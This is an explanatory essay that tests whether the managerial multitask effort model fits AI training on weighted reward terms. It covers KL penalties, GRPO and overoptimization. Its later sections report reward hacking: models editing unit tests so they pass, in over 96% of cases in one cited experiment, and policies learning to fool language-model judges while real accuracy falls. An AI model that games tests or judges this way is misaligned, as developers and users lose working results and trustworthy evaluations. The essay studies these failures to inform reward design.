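# Where managerial effort allocation fails as a model of training AI on weighted reward terms

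## How a bonus plan and an AI training run each use a weighted sum

The effort model is an economic theory about people whose pay depends on more than one measure. Economists picture a manager in that position as someone who finds work burdensome past some point and divides it among tasks according to what each task pays. Developers of AI systems use a similar formula. They score a system's output in several ways, multiply each score by a weight, add up the results, and train the system to increase the total. Because of this similarity, some researchers have used the manager as a model of the AI system. But the comparison depends on what happens after the formula is written, which may differ between the two cases.

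### The balanced scorecard

Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and David Norton introduced the balanced scorecard in a 1992 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. They kept financial results as the final test of a company's success and added measures of customers, internal processes, and "learning and growth", which includes staff skills. Kaplan (2010) describes an earlier example in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard*. In the 1950s, a staff group at General Electric proposed judging the company's divisions on profitability and seven nonfinancial measures, including market share, employee attitudes and public responsibility. General Electric never built the list into its incentives. Courts later convicted several of its units of price-fixing, and the managers blamed corporate pressure for short-term profit.

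The economist Michael Jensen complained that a scorecard "gives no score", so a manager who could raise profit a little by lowering customer satisfaction a little would have no principled way to decide whether to do it. Kaplan agreed that this matters for pay, since a company that bases bonuses on measured performance must either reward a single measure or put weights on several. But he did not accept that scorecards are mainly for setting pay. He wrote that few passengers would feel comfortable in a plane whose only instrument showed a weighted average of fuel, altitude and time to arrival, however well the pilot's incentives matched their own.

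Gibbons and Kaplan, in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, press this further. Companies also use scorecards to direct resources and to keep divisions coordinated, and people who deal with each other year after year may prefer to weigh the measures by judgement, without any fixed formula. The comparison with AI training therefore covers only part of what companies do with scorecards. It concerns the scorecard that someone has turned into a formula:

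bonus = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the manager's score on measure i, and the weight wᵢ is the money she gets for each point of it.

### How the manager responds

The standard account of how a manager responds to such a formula is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its motivating cases was the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. A model with one task and one kind of effort can't account for this concern, because stronger incentive pay in that model only makes people work harder. When there are several tasks, pay also affects how people divide their effort among them.

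The model has an employer (the principal) and a manager (the agent). The manager makes a single choice of how much effort to put into each task, e = (e₁, …, eₙ), at a personal cost C(e). This cost is strictly convex, which means roughly that each further unit of effort costs her more than the one before. Each measure is her effort on that task plus some luck, xᵢ = eᵢ + noise. Her pay is a salary s plus the weighted sum above.

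She also dislikes risk, and the luck in the measures makes her pay uncertain. Holmstrom and Milgrom choose their assumptions (a particular utility function and normally distributed noise) so that this dislike takes a simple form. Write ρ for her risk aversion and σᵢ² for the variance of the noise in measure i, and suppose that the noises are independent. The contract is then worth this much to her:

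s + Σ wᵢeᵢ − C(e) − ½ρ Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²

That is her salary, plus her expected bonus, minus the cost of the work, minus a discount for risk. She picks the efforts that make the whole expression largest. Neither the salary nor the risk discount contains e, so both drop out of her choice, and what remains is a balance between pay and toil. If she puts some effort into every task, the balance is

wᵢ = ∂C/∂eᵢ for every task i.

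The manager works at each task until the added burden of one more unit of effort equals the added bonus it would earn her. This is the model's first-order condition, and most of the comparison with AI depends on it.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the one-task case, in which the agent chooses the level of effort where its marginal cost equals the commission rate. He warns against taking the word "effort" literally. The model also fits a doctor treating a patient or a chief executive answering to a board, as long as the agent finds the service privately costly beyond some base level. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for a worker who enjoys the job up to a limit and needs incentives only to go past it.

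For example, suppose the cost of effort is ½(e₁² + e₂²), and the plan puts a weight of 0.3 on profit and 0.1 on customer satisfaction. The marginal cost of effort on each task equals the effort itself, so the manager chooses e₁ = 0.3 and e₂ = 0.1. She expects a bonus of 0.10 and bears a cost of 0.05. Doubling both weights doubles her efforts to 0.6 and 0.2, which raises the expected bonus to 0.40 and the cost to 0.20. She still splits her work three to one. In the effort model, the overall size of the weights therefore matters as well as the ratio between them.

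Suppose instead that the employer raises only the weight on profit, from 0.3 to 0.4. Effort on profit rises to 0.4 and effort on customers stays at 0.1, because in this cost function work on one task doesn't make the other more burdensome. It is more realistic to assume that the manager gets tired, so that it does. Adding a term 0.2e₁e₂ to the cost captures this. At the original weights, she now chooses effort of about 0.292 on profit and 0.042 on customers. When the weight on profit rises to 0.4, she chooses about 0.396 and 0.021. Her effort on customers halves even though its weight stays the same. Economists call such tasks substitutes, and Holmstrom and Milgrom give much of their attention to the extreme case, in which cost depends only on total effort.

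Differentiating the first-order condition with respect to the weights shows how effort responds to them. The matrix of responses is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the cost function C. If C is convex and its matrix of second derivatives is invertible, the diagonal of the inverse is positive, so raising the weight on a task increases effort on that task, whether effort on the other tasks rises or falls.

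The employer foresees all this and sets the weights accordingly. When the tasks are independent in cost and in noise, the best weight is

wᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + ρCᵢᵢσᵢ²),

where Bᵢ is what a unit of effort on task i is worth to the employer and Cᵢᵢ is the rate at which its marginal cost climbs. Go back to the simple cost function, where Cᵢᵢ = 1, and suppose that both tasks are worth the same, 0.4 a unit. Customer satisfaction is the harder of the two to measure: let ρσ² be 3 for it and ⅓ for profit. The formula then gives weights of 0.3 for profit and 0.1 for customers. An outsider who read the plan might conclude that the company cares three times as much about profit. It cares equally about both, and pays less for the one that it measures badly.

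*Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022), a review of this literature, uses separate symbols for what the principal values and what the principal pays for. Its example is Volkswagen, where executives and engineers stood to gain from higher American sales. They could raise sales by improving the cars or by cheating. A bonus on sales pays the same for both, though in the model the firm places a positive value on improving the cars and a negative value on cheating.

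### What training does with the weights

A language model assigns probabilities to the outputs that it might produce, and in the setting of training engineers call a system seen in this way a policy. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. Engineers often call these numbers "weights" as well, which is a nuisance. They have nothing to do with the w's of a bonus plan. Training changes the parameters, perhaps billions of them, while the reward weights are a handful of numbers that a developer supplies to the run. The objective is

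J(θ) = Σ w_k E[r_k],

where r_k is a reward term, one component of the score that an output receives, and E[r_k] is its average over the outputs that the policy produces with parameters θ.

In an invented example, a developer wants an assistant to give correct, short answers. The correctness term r₁ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The brevity term r₂ falls steadily from 1 for an empty answer to 0 for a 400-word one. The weights are 0.3 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the same numbers as in the manager's plan.

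A training step follows the pattern that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for systems that learn from human judgements. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, a reward model (a second network that stands in for the human judges) scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to update the policy's parameters. In the invented case, a simple check of the answer and a word count can replace the reward model. Suppose the policy produces four answers to one question.

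| Answer | Correct | Words | Weighted score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 100 | 0.375 | +0.165 |
| B | yes | 300 | 0.325 | +0.115 |
| C | no | 40 | 0.090 | −0.120 |
| D | no | 200 | 0.050 | −0.160 |

The last column shows each answer's advantage, which is its score minus a baseline, here the average of the four scores, 0.21. All four raw scores are positive, so without a baseline the step would raise the probability of every sampled answer, including the wrong ones, and only the average over a great many samples would separate the right answers from the wrong ones. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a baseline serves as a reference point and makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

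The step itself needs one more ingredient. For any answer y there is a direction in which to move the parameters so that y becomes more probable, namely the gradient of log π_θ(y), where π_θ(y) is the probability that the policy gives to y. The algorithm multiplies each answer's direction by the answer's advantage A(y) and averages:

∇J(θ) = E[A(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

This is the policy gradient, the direction that most increases the expected reward. The optimizer moves θ a small step in that direction, which makes answers like A and B more likely and answers like C and D less likely. The policy then generates a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

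Since J is a sum, so is its gradient: ∇J = Σ w_k ∇E[r_k]. Each weight only scales its own term's gradient, but it can still have a drastic effect. If we swap the two weights, so that correctness has 0.1 and brevity 0.3, and rescore the same four answers, answer C, which is short and wrong, now has an advantage of +0.04, and answer B, which is long and right, has one of −0.055. The step therefore reinforces C and suppresses B. Actual training objectives often include other parts, such as a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, but the weighted sum works the same way inside them.

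### Matching the two

Set side by side, the pieces pair up as follows.

| Bonus plan | Training run |
|---|---|
| Employer | Developer |
| Manager | Policy |
| Measure xᵢ | Reward term r_k |
| Weight wᵢ: money per point | Weight w_k: multiplier on the term's gradient |
| Effort eᵢ on a task | Optimization in favour of a term |
| Cost of effort C(e) | No obvious partner |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, brought the effort model into the discussion of AI rewards. They argue that a reward function resembles an incomplete contract. Nobody can write down every circumstance that matters, because some are unforeseen, some cost too much to draft terms for, and some require terms that no one can check. Under the heading "Measurement and Multi-tasking" they apply Holmstrom and Milgrom directly. A designer who thinks of fetching coffee as one task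 has set two, to fetch the coffee and to avoid harming the people in the break room. A designer of self-driving cars can reward a fast arrival without speeding or crashing, but has trouble rewarding the small courtesies that keep traffic moving. If the reward for speed is strong and the reward for courtesy is unreliable, the car may drive less courteously. The designer may therefore do better to weaken the reward for speed, or to leave out some easily measured outcome, much as a school may do better to pay its teachers a flat salary.

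Others have since built on the principal-agent framework. According to *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used it in 2020 to study AI systems whose reward leaves out part of what people care about. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's contribution as mostly conceptual and replaces it with an explicit optimization problem in which the language model is the agent. Wang and Huang use the boldest wording in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). They call the relation between designer and AI agent "a precise instance" of the multitask problem, but claim only that the agent behaves *as if* it divided effort.

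Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are mainly concerned with what a reward omits or captures poorly. Their argument needs very little of the economics, only that optimization favours what the score contains and that this can come at the expense of what it leaves out. Using the manager to model how training is divided among the terms in the score, and inferring that division from the weights, also requires the first-order condition and the assumptions it depends on.

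### The employee drops out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise an obvious objection to comparing human agents with AI systems. Human agents have utility functions of their own, which is why they need incentives, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. They answer that the goal in the reward function can differ from the one the designer intended, and that when it does, the human and the machine are in conflict whether or not anyone planned it. This seems right about outcomes, but the policy still differs from a manager.

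A manager reads the bonus plan, works out what it pays for, and acts on that. During training, the weights are in the code that scores the outputs, and they affect the policy only through changes to θ. A developer could describe the scoring rule in a prompt, but the algorithm runs the same way without one. A manager wants the money because she can spend it on something else, but the reward in training is a number that the algorithm uses to compute a step, not something the policy has. A manager also demands compensation when noise in a performance measure makes her income uncertain, whereas noise in a reward term only makes the gradient estimate worse. Finally, a manager can refuse the contract, which a policy in training cannot do. In the framework that Georgiadis reviews, the agent can take an outside option such as another job, so the employer has to offer at least as much.

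People also consider things that their contracts leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She understands that if she broke it, she would lose money or reputation, or at least feel bad. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase, and they expect the robot to ignore it.

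Some of these differences weaken the effort model more than others. Risk and the freedom to quit hardly affect how the manager allocates effort, because they enter her calculation through the risk discount and the salary, neither of which contains e. If she were indifferent to risk and unable to quit, she would choose the same efforts at the same weights. The employer, however, would no longer have a reason to pay only 0.1 for a noisy measure worth 0.4. The objection that an AI system bears no risk therefore applies to the model's account of how the weights are set, but not to its account of the response to them. On an "as if" reading, the model does not even require a wish for money, provided that its predictions are correct.

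The managerial model also depends on the cost of effort, C(e). Without it, the condition wᵢ = ∂C/∂eᵢ has no right-hand side, and a manager would put unlimited effort into every task with a positive weight. A defender of the comparison therefore has to identify what plays the role of C(e) in training and explain why the model's other predictions should follow, but need not claim that the policy is like an employee. This defence rests on five premises.

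1. Optimization is costly. Something in training plays the part of C(e): a charge that grows as training pushes harder on a term, and that stops the push short of the maximum.

2. More weight means more priority. Raising w_k makes the trained system do better on term k, as raising the weight on profit made the manager work harder at profit, and where two terms are equally hard to improve, the heavier one gets more.

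3. Terms compete only for effort. In the worked examples the tasks got in each other's way through the manager's fatigue and through nothing else. For the assistant this would mean that cutting an answer to 100 words never in itself removes something that the answer needed in order to be right. Holmstrom and Milgrom can fold other kinds of interference into C(e) by redefining what the agent chooses, but C(e) then records more than what the work costs her.

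4. Compromises are reachable. The first-order condition holds when every task gets some effort, which economists call an interior solution. Carried over to training, it presupposes that policies exist which do moderately well on each term, that one of them maximizes the weighted sum, and that a sequence of small gradient steps arrives there.

5. Weights are chosen as statements of value. A developer who sets 0.3 and 0.1 is supposed to mean that correctness matters three times as much as brevity. The effort model does not itself imply this, as the employer who valued both tasks at 0.4 shows, but people commonly read a scorecard that way, and the comparison invites them to read a reward function that way too.

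## Whether training has anything like the cost of effort

In the effort model, the manager's cost of effort determines how much she works for the company. It also makes the overall size of her pay matter, which is why doubling both weights doubled her efforts. If work on one task makes work on another more tiring, paying her for a new task reduces her effort on the tasks the company already pays for.

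That last effect can be large. Take the cost function with the extra term 0.2e₁e₂, and suppose the plan at first pays only for customer satisfaction, at 0.1 a point. The manager chooses effort of 0.1 on customers and none on profit. If the company then adds 0.3 a point for profit, her effort on customers drops to about 0.042, although the weight on customer satisfaction hasn't changed. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Up to some limit the contractor doesn't mind working, and will divide his attention as the homeowner asks. Since his cost depends only on his total attention, he will shift all of it to speed for any punctuality bonus, however small. The best linear contract in this model is a fixed fee, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

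If training has a counterpart to C(e), it should produce effects like these.

### The weighted sum on its own

The bare training objective, J(θ) = Σ w_k E[r_k], produces none of them. Doubling every weight doubles J for every policy, so the same policy still scores highest. Doubling the invented assistant's weights from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.2 leaves its best policy unchanged, whereas the same change would make the manager work twice as hard.

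Doubling the weights doubles the gradient, and the simplest optimizer would then take steps twice as long. Common algorithms remove most of this effect. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives this formula, in which doubling all the rewards cancels out. The widely used optimizer Adam also adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that the scale of the objective therefore makes little difference to Adam.

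J contains no penalty for difficulty either. A language model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes a pass through the network, whatever the token is. A right answer and a wrong answer of equal length therefore use the same computation. Learning from them also takes the same computation, because the algorithm just multiplies a gradient by the answer's advantage, which is a single number. The developer pays for the computation, but J does not include that cost. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when the reward checks only correctness and the objective contains nothing else, every policy that gives only correct answers reaches the same maximum. A policy that finds an ingenious proof for each problem therefore scores the same as one that repeats a standard proof.

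Compatible reward terms can also reach their maximum together. Training on mathematics often combines rewards for giving the right answer and for putting it in a required format, such as a box. A policy that is always right and always uses the box earns the maximum reward on both terms, so at that optimum adding the format term has not reduced correctness.

Real training runs seldom reach the best policy, though, and most involve more than a weighted sum. A defender of the comparison could argue that the missing cost of effort comes from a KL penalty, the limited number of training steps, limits or penalties on answer length, or the network's limited capacity. (Wang and Huang assume a finite resource as an axiom.) Some of these act as penalties that a high enough reward can outweigh, while others set a fixed amount that the reward terms have to share. The table shows what each arrangement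 restores, assuming the terms do not otherwise help or hinder one another.

| Arrangement | Settles how far training goes | Overall size of the weights matters | A new term draws from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, fixed price | yes | yes, unless the algorithm rescales rewards separately | no |
| KL cap | yes | no | yes |
| Fixed number of steps, raw rewards | yes | yes | no |
| Fixed number of steps, rescaled rewards | yes | no | yes |
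| Length penalty among the reward terms | for length only | no | no |
| Limit on length | for length only | no | yes, among terms that need words |
| Limited capacity | sets a ceiling | no | yes, once the network is full |

No row has a yes in every column. The manager's cost of effort, when her tasks are substitutes, has all three effects at once.

### The KL penalty as a price

The KL penalty is the most natural candidate. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, which is usually the model from which this stage of training began:

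KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), summed over all outputs y.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The developer multiplies the divergence by a coefficient β, which acts as the price, and subtracts the result from the expected reward. For a single prompt, training then maximizes

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where R(y) = Σ w_k r_k(y) is the weighted score of output y.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy step by step. The probabilities must sum to one, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

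R(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

This is the nearest thing in training to the manager's first-order condition. It balances an output's reward against the charge for making that output more likely. Solving for π(y) and gathering the constants gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β).

The best policy is the reference model with each output's probability scaled according to its reward. When β is above zero, any output that the reference model might produce keeps a nonzero probability, so the penalty prevents a complete collapse onto one kind of answer. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows this in a related model.

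Suppose that the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, that correctness is the only reward term, and that the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. The best policy is right about 40% of the time with a weight of 0.1 on correctness, and about 65% of the time with a weight of 0.2. The penalty therefore determines how far training goes, and it makes the overall size of the weights matter, since doubling them all has the same effect as halving β. In GRPO, however, doubling the weights changes nothing if the algorithm first rescales the rewards and then applies the penalty separately.

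The penalty does not make reward terms compete as a tired manager's tasks do. Suppose the developer adds a second term for a polite tone, also with a weight of 0.2, and that 20% of the reference model's answers are polite, independently of whether they are correct. The factor exp(R(y)/β) then splits into one part for each term, and the best policy is still right 65% of the time. More generally, a small increase in w₂ changes the average of r₁ at the rate Cov(r₁, r₂)/β, where Cov is the covariance of the two scores over the policy's outputs. Adding a term therefore lowers the average score on an old one only if the terms themselves conflict, meaning that outputs that score well on one tend to score badly on the other. The manager's customers, in contrast, lost out even though serving them did not conflict with profit.

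A cap on the divergence reverses the result. Suppose the developer sets the cap at 0.474 nats, the divergence needed to move from 20% to 65% correct. Correctness alone still reaches 65%. When politeness is added at equal weight, the best policy uses half of the allowed divergence on each, and both reach only 51%. Doubling both weights now has no effect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. This works more like a cap than a fixed penalty per nat.

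### Unlikely is different from difficult

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call the amount of divergence that a developer allows "optimization effort". Their mathematics gives the phrase some support. They model the true rewards of possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that a policy within K nats of a reference that ignores reward can improve the average reward by at most σ√(2K). An improvement of g therefore requires at least g²/(2σ²) nats. This minimum has the same quadratic form as the manager's cost ½e², so each further gain of the same size adds more to it than the one before.

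The two costs still measure different things, because the formula for the divergence has no term for how hard an output is to produce. If the reference model gives some output a probability p, and training moves all of the policy's probability onto it, the sum in the definition has a single term and the divergence is ln(1/p). This is 4.6 nats for p = 0.01 and 13.8 nats for p = 0.000001. The same figures apply when training moves all of the probability onto a kind of output, such as all correct proofs of a theorem, if p is the total probability of that kind and the policy keeps its members in their original proportions.

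Unlikely behavior and difficult behavior overlap, because a model rarely solves problems that are hard for it, but a behavior can easily be unlikely without being difficult. Beginning every answer with the same odd phrase is trivial, yet the reference model may almost never do it, so the penalty is high. The penalty for strengthening a bad habit that the reference model already has is very small.

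The distinction matters most when a score has a loophole. Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests. The reference model repairs the program properly once in a hundred attempts, and equally often edits the tests so that they always pass. A programmer who finds honest repair tiring might cheat because cheating is less work. In training, the penalty for putting all the probability on either behaviour is the same 4.6 nats, so only the difference in score favours one over the other. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, proves from the closed form that if two outputs have equal reference probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy is exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in their rewards. If editing the tests scores 0.05 higher than repairing the program and β is 0.01, the best policy edits the tests about 148 times as often as it repairs the program.

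Divergence is also a poor measure of the work behind an improvement. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n−1)/n, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples multiplies the computation by 60 but raises the divergence only from about 6 nats to 10. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to improve the score. Gao and colleagues describe divergence as a resource that a method uses up, and conclude that it cannot be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

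The penalty also depends on where in an answer a change falls, because the penalty, like a language model's log-probability for an answer, is a sum over tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies models trained without an answer key, on a reward for agreeing with the majority of their own attempts. Such a model can always agree with itself by giving one fixed final answer, which changes only a few tokens and so incurs little penalty. If it instead forced agreement by changing its reasoning throughout, the penalty would grow in proportion to the reasoning's length. The paper proposes leaving the answer tokens out of both the reward gradient and the penalty.

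### Overoptimization

Developers use the KL penalty mainly to limit overoptimization, in which a score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or declines. Their experience also shows whether the penalty stops training short of the maximum in practice.

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used these as proxies when training the policy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point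 and a and b are fitted constants.

Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty. At any given divergence, runs with the penalty had a higher proxy score but about the same gold score as runs without it. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, which they compare to stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. It supports the defender on how far training goes, but the penalty did not steer the policy towards better outputs.

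Kwa and colleagues found a case in which a penalty on divergence from the reference model need not restrain training at all. Suppose the reference model produces some output once in a million times, and an error in the reward model gives that output a score of 10,000. A policy that produces it once in a thousand times gains about 10 points of expected reward while diverging by about 0.006 nats. They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that scores become rare only slowly as they get more extreme, some policies have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small divergence. If reward errors cause the heavy tail, the extra reward may not improve true quality. In their model, if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

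The two reward models tested looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found strings so improbable that producing the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The problem can't occur when rewards have a fixed maximum, as both of the invented assistant's terms do. But most later failures of the KL penalty did not require an extreme score.

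*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model must combine a few integers to reach a target, then return a solution file and an unchanged test file. Training rewards the model if its solution passes whatever test file it returns, so the model can also earn the reward by editing the test. The weight β on the penalty for diverging from the reference model was set to 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the rate of cheating stayed above 96% at every setting. The paper's explanation is that a cheating answer reuses many of the reference model's tokens and so stays close to it. The penalties were also very small. If the reference model cheated only once in a hundred attempts, cheating every time would incur a penalty of 0.046 at β = 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for passing.

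*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained policies on scores from language-model judges. When the judges scored answers without first reasoning in writing, the policies learned to earn nearly full marks from them, while a stronger judge's ratings of the same answers fell sharply. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this in this experiment either.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues obtained better results from the penalty under some conditions in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained two small models on grade-school mathematics, used either a fixed rule or a language-model judge to check the answers, and measured accuracy on test problems.

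| Checker | Parameters | Before training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With a penalty, the larger model improved well beyond its starting point, but without one it learned to fool the judge and almost stopped solving the problems. A rule that compares answers is much harder to fool, so there the penalty had little to prevent and lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points. Ackermann and colleagues got higher accuracy in all four settings with a different method, which steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when the parameters change slightly.

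These experiments suggest that a KL penalty can restrain overoptimization if its coefficient, β, is large enough and the exploit is rare in the reference model. The penalty also holds back real improvement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can follow a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Aouad and colleagues, who study learned reward models, tie the useful amount of divergence to the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, so by their formula ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. The right penalty depends on how far the developer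 can trust the score, and a developer who trusts it completely can set β to zero, whereas a company has no such control over how tiring its manager finds her work.

### Training steps

A defender of the managerial model might say that reward terms compete for a training run's limited steps as tasks compete for a manager's hours. Stopping a run does limit how far training goes, and it can also limit the damage from a faulty reward. In the experiments with language-model judges, overoptimization set in later when the judges were larger, so a developer who stopped early enough could have avoided the worst of it.

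The effects of doubling all the weights or adding an unrelated reward term depend on whether the algorithm rescales rewards. With raw rewards and a simple optimizer, doubling the weights doubles each step, so training gets further before it ends, and adding a term doesn't change the old term's contribution to each step. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so doubling the weights has no effect, but adding a term shrinks the old term's contribution. If the two terms are independent and vary equally, their sum has a standard deviation √2 times as large as the old term's alone, and the old term's contribution falls to about 71% of what it was.

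A manager stops when the bonus for more work no longer outweighs the burden, but a training run may reach its last step while still improving quickly on every term. The terms that have improved most by then may simply be those that training improves fastest, regardless of what a balance of costs and rewards would favour. Ackermann and colleagues saw something like this when they rewarded both correctness and format. Without any penalty, the smaller model concentrated on format, which was easier, and reached lower accuracy than it did with their method.

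Giving a run more steps doesn't always repair such an imbalance. Another of their experiments rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the kinds of question the model had found easiest before training, and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the kinds it had found hardest. These changes are small, but a manager with more hours would have no reason to do worse at the hard tasks.

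### The length of answers

Parts of an answer can compete for a limited number of words. If a model may list only twenty references, each one on economics leaves less room for one on history. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* includes this kind of limit in its principal-agent model to represent the computation an AI may use while answering. The limit caps the combined amount of everything in the output. Raising it allows a larger output but does not widen the range of mixtures a designer can obtain by changing the reward.

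A limit on response length restores the competition between reward terms, as long as satisfying those terms takes words. For example, correctness may require an explanation, and safety may require a warning. But getting the last digit of a sum right takes no more space than getting it wrong, so the limit creates no tradeoff between that and satisfying other terms.

A length penalty, such as the invented assistant's brevity term, lowers the reward for each extra word. At a weight of 0.1, a hundred extra words lower the reward by 0.025. A right answer adds 0.3, so the extra words increase the total reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than about 8 percentage points. This is very close to how the manager weighs her next hour of work. But brevity is itself a reward term, so doubling every weight also doubles the penalty on words, and the best length stays the same. The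 penalty per word is also the same at any length, so adding a term that needs words of its own does not raise the penalty on words that serve the old terms.

Penalizing length does not reliably reduce overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the relation between divergence and quality, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

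### Capacity

A network has a finite number of parameters, so at some point learning to do one thing better may mean doing another worse. A new reward term can then take up capacity that other terms were using, as substitute tasks compete for effort in economic models. Finite capacity also limits what training can achieve, but it does not make the overall scale of the reward weights matter, because doubling them all does not change which achievable policy is best.

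The evidence that capacity governs overoptimization is mixed. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. With the direct methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, as did models allowed less divergence. In that case, limited capacity seems to have led models to learn what was easiest, much as too few training steps can.

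*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent with a fixed, imperfect objective that depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and disaster comes from an agent that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the disaster and still produces something valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner benefits similarly from muted incentives, getting courtesy and care by not paying for speed. But the contractor could have worked faster and chose not to, whereas the limited agent chooses the policy that best serves its objective among those available to it. Economists would call the agent's limit a lack of ability, which they keep separate from the cost of effort.

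## How a change in weight changes behaviour

In the effort model, a small change in a weight produces a small change in effort. When the weight on profit rose from 0.3 to 0.4, for example, the manager's effort on profit rose with it. Applied to training, the model implies that a developer who puts more weight on a reward term gets more of what the term measures.

For a policy that really does maximize the training objective, part of this follows from simple algebra. Let π be the best policy at the original weights, and π′ the best policy after the developer raises w_k and nothing else. At the original weights π scores at least as high as π′, and at the new weights π′ scores at least as high as π. Adding the two inequalities cancels every other term and leaves

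(w′_k − w_k)(E_π′[r_k] − E_π[r_k]) ≥ 0.

The average score on term k therefore can't fall when its weight rises, and a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient doesn't change this. But the inequality also holds if the score stays the same, and real runs stop before they reach the best policy. How much a term has improved by then depends on several things besides its weight.

### Scale and variation

The effect of a weight depends partly on the scale of the scores. If a developer scores brevity from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 and leaves its weight at 0.1, the term counts a hundred times as much. The same is true of a bonus plan that pays per point, so scale alone is no objection to comparing AI training with managerial effort allocation.

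A policy-gradient step compares sampled outputs, so a term on which they all score the same has no effect on the comparison. The invented assistant's four answers scored 1, 1, 0 and 0 on correctness, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.75, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.5 on brevity, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Correctness has three times the weight of brevity, but its weighted scores vary about six times as much. If all four answers had been wrong, correctness would not have influenced the step, whatever its weight.

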